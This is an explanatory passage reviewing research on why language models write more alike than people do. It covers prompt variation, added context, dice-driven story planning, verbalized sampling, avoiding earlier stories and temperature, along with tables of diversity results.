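Haase and colleagues measured how much a prompt matters compared with the choice of model. In December 2025, they asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt. They ran each version 100 times per model, which produced 12,000 outputs. Five versions added a strategy, such as an example, a creative persona or an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Four made only minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each output. They then divided the variation among outputs into four parts.

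| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Chance | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did. Chance accounted for only a small share of the variation, partly because an output contained about 48 ideas on average, and random differences between ideas mostly cancel out when averaged over that many. Chance would probably account for more if each output were a single metaphor. The prompt's share also depends on which prompts the researchers chose, and would presumably be smaller if all ten had differed only in spelling and word order.

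These percentages describe differences in average originality, not in variety. A prompt that made every answer more original by the same amount would account for more of the variation in the table, but the answers to it could be as alike as before.

### Novel ideas that stay alike

Something similar happened when Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, gave five models 81 short design assignments, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. They combined these with 25 prompts. Two were plain requests, used as a baseline, 19 followed established methods such as brainstorming, and four were designed for language models. One of these four asked for "wild, futuristic, or playful directions".

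All the prompts based on a method produced more novel ideas than the plain requests. Short instructions to be wild or unconventional generally did better than long prompts that took the model through a creativity method step by step. The ideas from all five models were still similar to one another and heavily skewed toward digital technology.

This is partly because Carichon and colleagues measured novelty as an idea's distance from the ideas that the plain prompts produced. If a request for something wild moved all five models from mobile apps to the same kind of futuristic device, every idea would count as novel, but the models' ideas would be no more different from one another. The researchers also added adjectives to the assignments, and surprising adjectives made the ideas more novel but more alike.

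The study covers ideas for products and services and includes no human ideas for comparison, so it cannot show how much variety was possible. But its results agree with those of the metaphor experiment, in which rewording the prompt changed what each model wrote more than it made the models differ from one another.

### The cold-start argument

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that a ten-thousand-word story requires at least ten thousand choices. Someone who writes a short prompt makes only a few of them, so the model has to fill in the rest, and Chiang thinks it does so with an average of what other writers have chosen. In a student class project, Ghods and colleagues build on this argument but are more hopeful. They suggest that models have a cold-start problem, because every run begins from the same few words while different people begin from different places. By their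 reasoning, a model given more to start from should write as variedly as people do.

They tested this with two collections from Reddit. The first had 100 writing prompts with up to ten human stories each, and GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large wrote stories from the prompts alone. The second had 100 unconnected human stories, and the same models received the first half of each and wrote the rest.

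| What the models received | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Share of unique two-word sequences | 85% | 63–73% |
| Prompt only | Variance in style | 2.11 | 0.34–0.50 |
| First half of a story | Share of unique two-word sequences | 74% | 66–72% |
| First half of a story | Variance in style | 1.49 | 1.67–2.40 |

When the models were given only a prompt, their stories varied less than people's in wording, style and embeddings. When they were given half a story to continue, the gap in wording shrank, their style varied more than people's, and the distributions of cosine similarity for the two groups overlapped completely. Giving the models 30% or 70% of the story instead made little difference.

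The two comparisons differ, however, because the first applies the embedding test to stories written from the same prompt, while the second applies it to continuations of 100 different openings. Even if a model had only one way to finish each story, its continuations would still have 100 different subjects, because people had already supplied them. A better test is to ask for many continuations of one opening. Xu and colleagues did this with Kafka's story about the policeman, and the continuations were still similar despite the human opening.

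Adding context also did not remove the difference in tone. About 30% of the human stories were negative, but the models' stories were more often positive in both collections.

The students acknowledge these limits. They write that their results reveal more about flaws in similarity metrics than about sameness in general, and that added context reduces sameness "below a level detectable by our metrics". They also say that a source of randomness works as well as human-written context, but they list a test of random words without a story opening as a future experiment.

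### Random choices in place of a human opening

A later experiment gives better evidence that random material can help. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model plan each story using random choices. For a story about a dog, the model first lists the decisions it has to make, such as the setting and the dog's role. It then lists several possible settings, and a program picks one at random. The model lists roles that would suit that setting, the program picks again, and so on until the plan is complete. If the program picks ancient Rome, the next list may include gladiators, which would be unlikely to appear in a list for a modern suburb.

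The researchers tested this on requests for fiction from WildChat. They labelled eight features of each story, such as premise, setting and tone, and used the Vendi Score to calculate an effective number for each feature. They counted only stories that scored above 95% of the average quality of the model's ordinary answers, so nonsense could not raise the result. The next table shows the average effective number for the full method and four weaker versions, based on 128 stories per request by Claude Opus 4.8.

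| How the plan came about | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Model lists options, dice choose, each choice affects the next list | 10.1 |
| The same, but each decision ignores the others | 8.4 |
| Model lists complete plans | 8.2 |
| Model makes each decision without a list | 7.5 |
| Model lists options and makes its own "random" choice | 6.8 |

In the last row, the model could name the alternatives, but when it chose among them itself, it tended to pick options near the middle of the list. When the choice was made by rolling dice, the picks were spread evenly and the effective number rose by half. Similarly, having a program draw characters' names from several proposed sets removed most of the repetition.

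This supports a modified version of the cold-start argument. A model can write more varied stories if something outside it makes each run start differently, and that doesn't have to be a human story. But the random material has to be meaningful. When Geng and colleagues put a random string of characters in the prompt and told Claude to let it inform the answer, the answers varied much less. On general chat requests, this method needed nearly 38 times as many answers as the dice to cover the same range.

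The dice also led to stories that the other methods never produced. Asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person, while all its other stories used the third. But the 128 stories were still repetitive, with an effective number of about ten, and the study has no human stories to show what a good result would be.

### Several answers with probabilities

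A simpler method is verbalized sampling, from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the typicality bias. The user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In a stricter version, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a chatbot gives the most typical answer to whatever it receives, so a request for one joke produces a well-worn joke and a request for a range of jokes produces a range. This can work even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate, as long as asking for them makes the model write a more varied set.

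Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Diversity, measured with embeddings, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Three direct answers to the opening "Without a goodbye" all began with a woman called Elara vanishing, her side of the bed cold. The three published examples from verbalized sampling are about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

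The bigger models gained more. The method also raised the diversity of preference-trained Tulu 3's poems from 10.8% to about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level.

People also compared pairs of texts, rating them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
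| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The 25.7% improvement that the paper highlights matches the figure for poems. The improvement was 12% for stories and 64% for jokes, but nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, with or without probabilities.

Two later studies give reason to doubt that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one plain list. With as many as 100 answers from GPT-4o to simple questions, the plain list covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the list with probabilities covered 87.2%. A plain list is likely to work best for short answers like these. Geng and colleagues tuned the length of the list, collected up to 512 answers per prompt, and also found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling. The human ratings of poems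 and stories are still evidence that the probabilities help, but those ratings cover only ten topics per task.

Lists of either kind can repeat the same stories from one list to the next, and mean similarity can understate this repetition. Zhang and colleagues collected their 30 answers as six lists of five. Suppose a model wrote the same five varied stories in every list. Only 75 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 stories would be identical, so the collection would get 83% of the diversity score of 30 different stories, even though every user would see the same five.

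Geng and colleagues found signs of this problem. List methods produced much less variety when the model always chose the most likely next word, which removes the randomness between one list and the next. Lists also worked less well for stories than for short answers, because fewer stories fit in one response. Verbalized sampling therefore works well for someone who wants several openings to choose from, but it is less certain to reduce sameness across thousands of separate chats.

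### Avoiding earlier stories

Another approach is to show a model existing stories and ask for a different one. D K and Hatzel tried this in the experiment that tested which of two stories was closer to a third. The models took turns, and each received all the earlier stories for the same prompt, including those by other models in its group, with instructions to write a story as different from them as possible.

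This is a much stronger intervention than asking a model to be creative, but it had little effect. Stories by the same model became less alike, but most were still closer to each other than to stories by other models. The models' stories also remained much closer to one another than to human ones. These comparisons were made by a small model trained to judge similarity, whose judgments had matched people's 77% of the time.

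The test may understate the improvement because it records only which story is closer, not by how much. In the earlier geometric example, the average squared distance was 4 between two models' stories and 15 between a model's story and a person's. If the spread of the models' stories tripled, these distances would rise to 12 and 19. The models' stories would be far more varied but still, on average, closer to one another than to the human story. So the result shows that the models did not reach human variety, but it is weaker evidence that their plots hardly changed.

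### Raising the temperature

D K and Hatzel also had three versions of the small OLMo 3 write stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Self-similarity, the measure from the triplet experiment, fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose for the version with supervised fine-tuning and no preference training. It hardly changed for the two versions with preference training. Changing top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three.

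These temperatures go no higher than the usual default, so the experiment mostly shows that lowering the temperature did not make the later versions' plots more alike. Raising it above the default can make the text break down long before sensible alternatives become common. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model about to name a setting gives "lighthouse" a probability of 98% and "bakery" 1%, and divides the last 1% equally among 1,000 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "bakery" rises only to 2.4%, while the senseless words together get 74%.

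Top-k sampling can exclude most of the senseless words, but Geng and colleagues found that this was not enough for stories. At a temperature of 1, stories by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had an effective number of 5.25. At a temperature of 3, with the choice limited to the 20 most likely words, it was 0.44, presumably because few stories were still good enough to count. Limiting the choice to ten words raised it only to 3.07. At many points in a sentence only one or two words fit, so even the tenth most likely word may be wrong. The dice raised the model's figure to 9.44 because they randomized the setting and characters and left the choice of words to the model.

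A smaller increase in temperature can be useful alongside other methods. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems and found that combining verbalized sampling with a change in temperature balanced diversity and quality better than either method alone.

### What people bring to a short prompt

The cold-start argument is right that people have a source of variety that a chatbot lacks. Fifty people asked to "Write a metaphor about time" have read different books, and one may be waiting for a train while another may have just been to a funeral. A chatbot given the same request in 50 new chats has the same training and instructions each time, and only the random draws differ.

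Whether this makes the usual comparison unfair depends on the question. The bare prompt is the right test of what happens when millions of people make a casual request, because that is what they type. The chatbot's lack of a personal history is then part of the explanation for the sameness, and there is no reason to correct for it. But if the question is whether a model can write as variedly as people, the bare prompt tests its habits more than its ability, as the dice experiment shows.

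Missing context cannot explain all the sameness across models, since models also differ in their training. The lack of a request for originality doesn't fully explain it either. In the study of five-sentence stories, researchers told both people and models to avoid the obvious plot, and the models' stories were still more alike than people's. Researchers have not yet given people the poet prompt or asked them to avoid what most others would write. Such prompts might make people's metaphors more varied too, and the gap between people and models would then shrink by less than the models' results suggest.

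A fair test of ability would give people and models the same added context. Researchers could randomly draw 20 combinations of a setting, a character and an event, then collect stories from ten people and ten runs of a model for each combination. The context should not come from the human stories in the comparison, because some of the variety in the model's stories would then come from the stories they are being compared with. A second group of people and model runs would receive only the request, without the added context.

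The researchers would then need to separate the variety within each combination from the variety between combinations. If every combination has the same number of stories, the stories' average squared distance from their common centre equals the average spread within combinations plus the spread between the combinations' centres. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bare request gives a spread of 10 for people and 2 for the model. With the added context, the spread between combinations might be 8 for both, and the spread within them 6 for people and 2 for the model. The model's total would then be 10, as high as people's was with the bare request, but its stories from any one combination would be as alike as those from the bare request.
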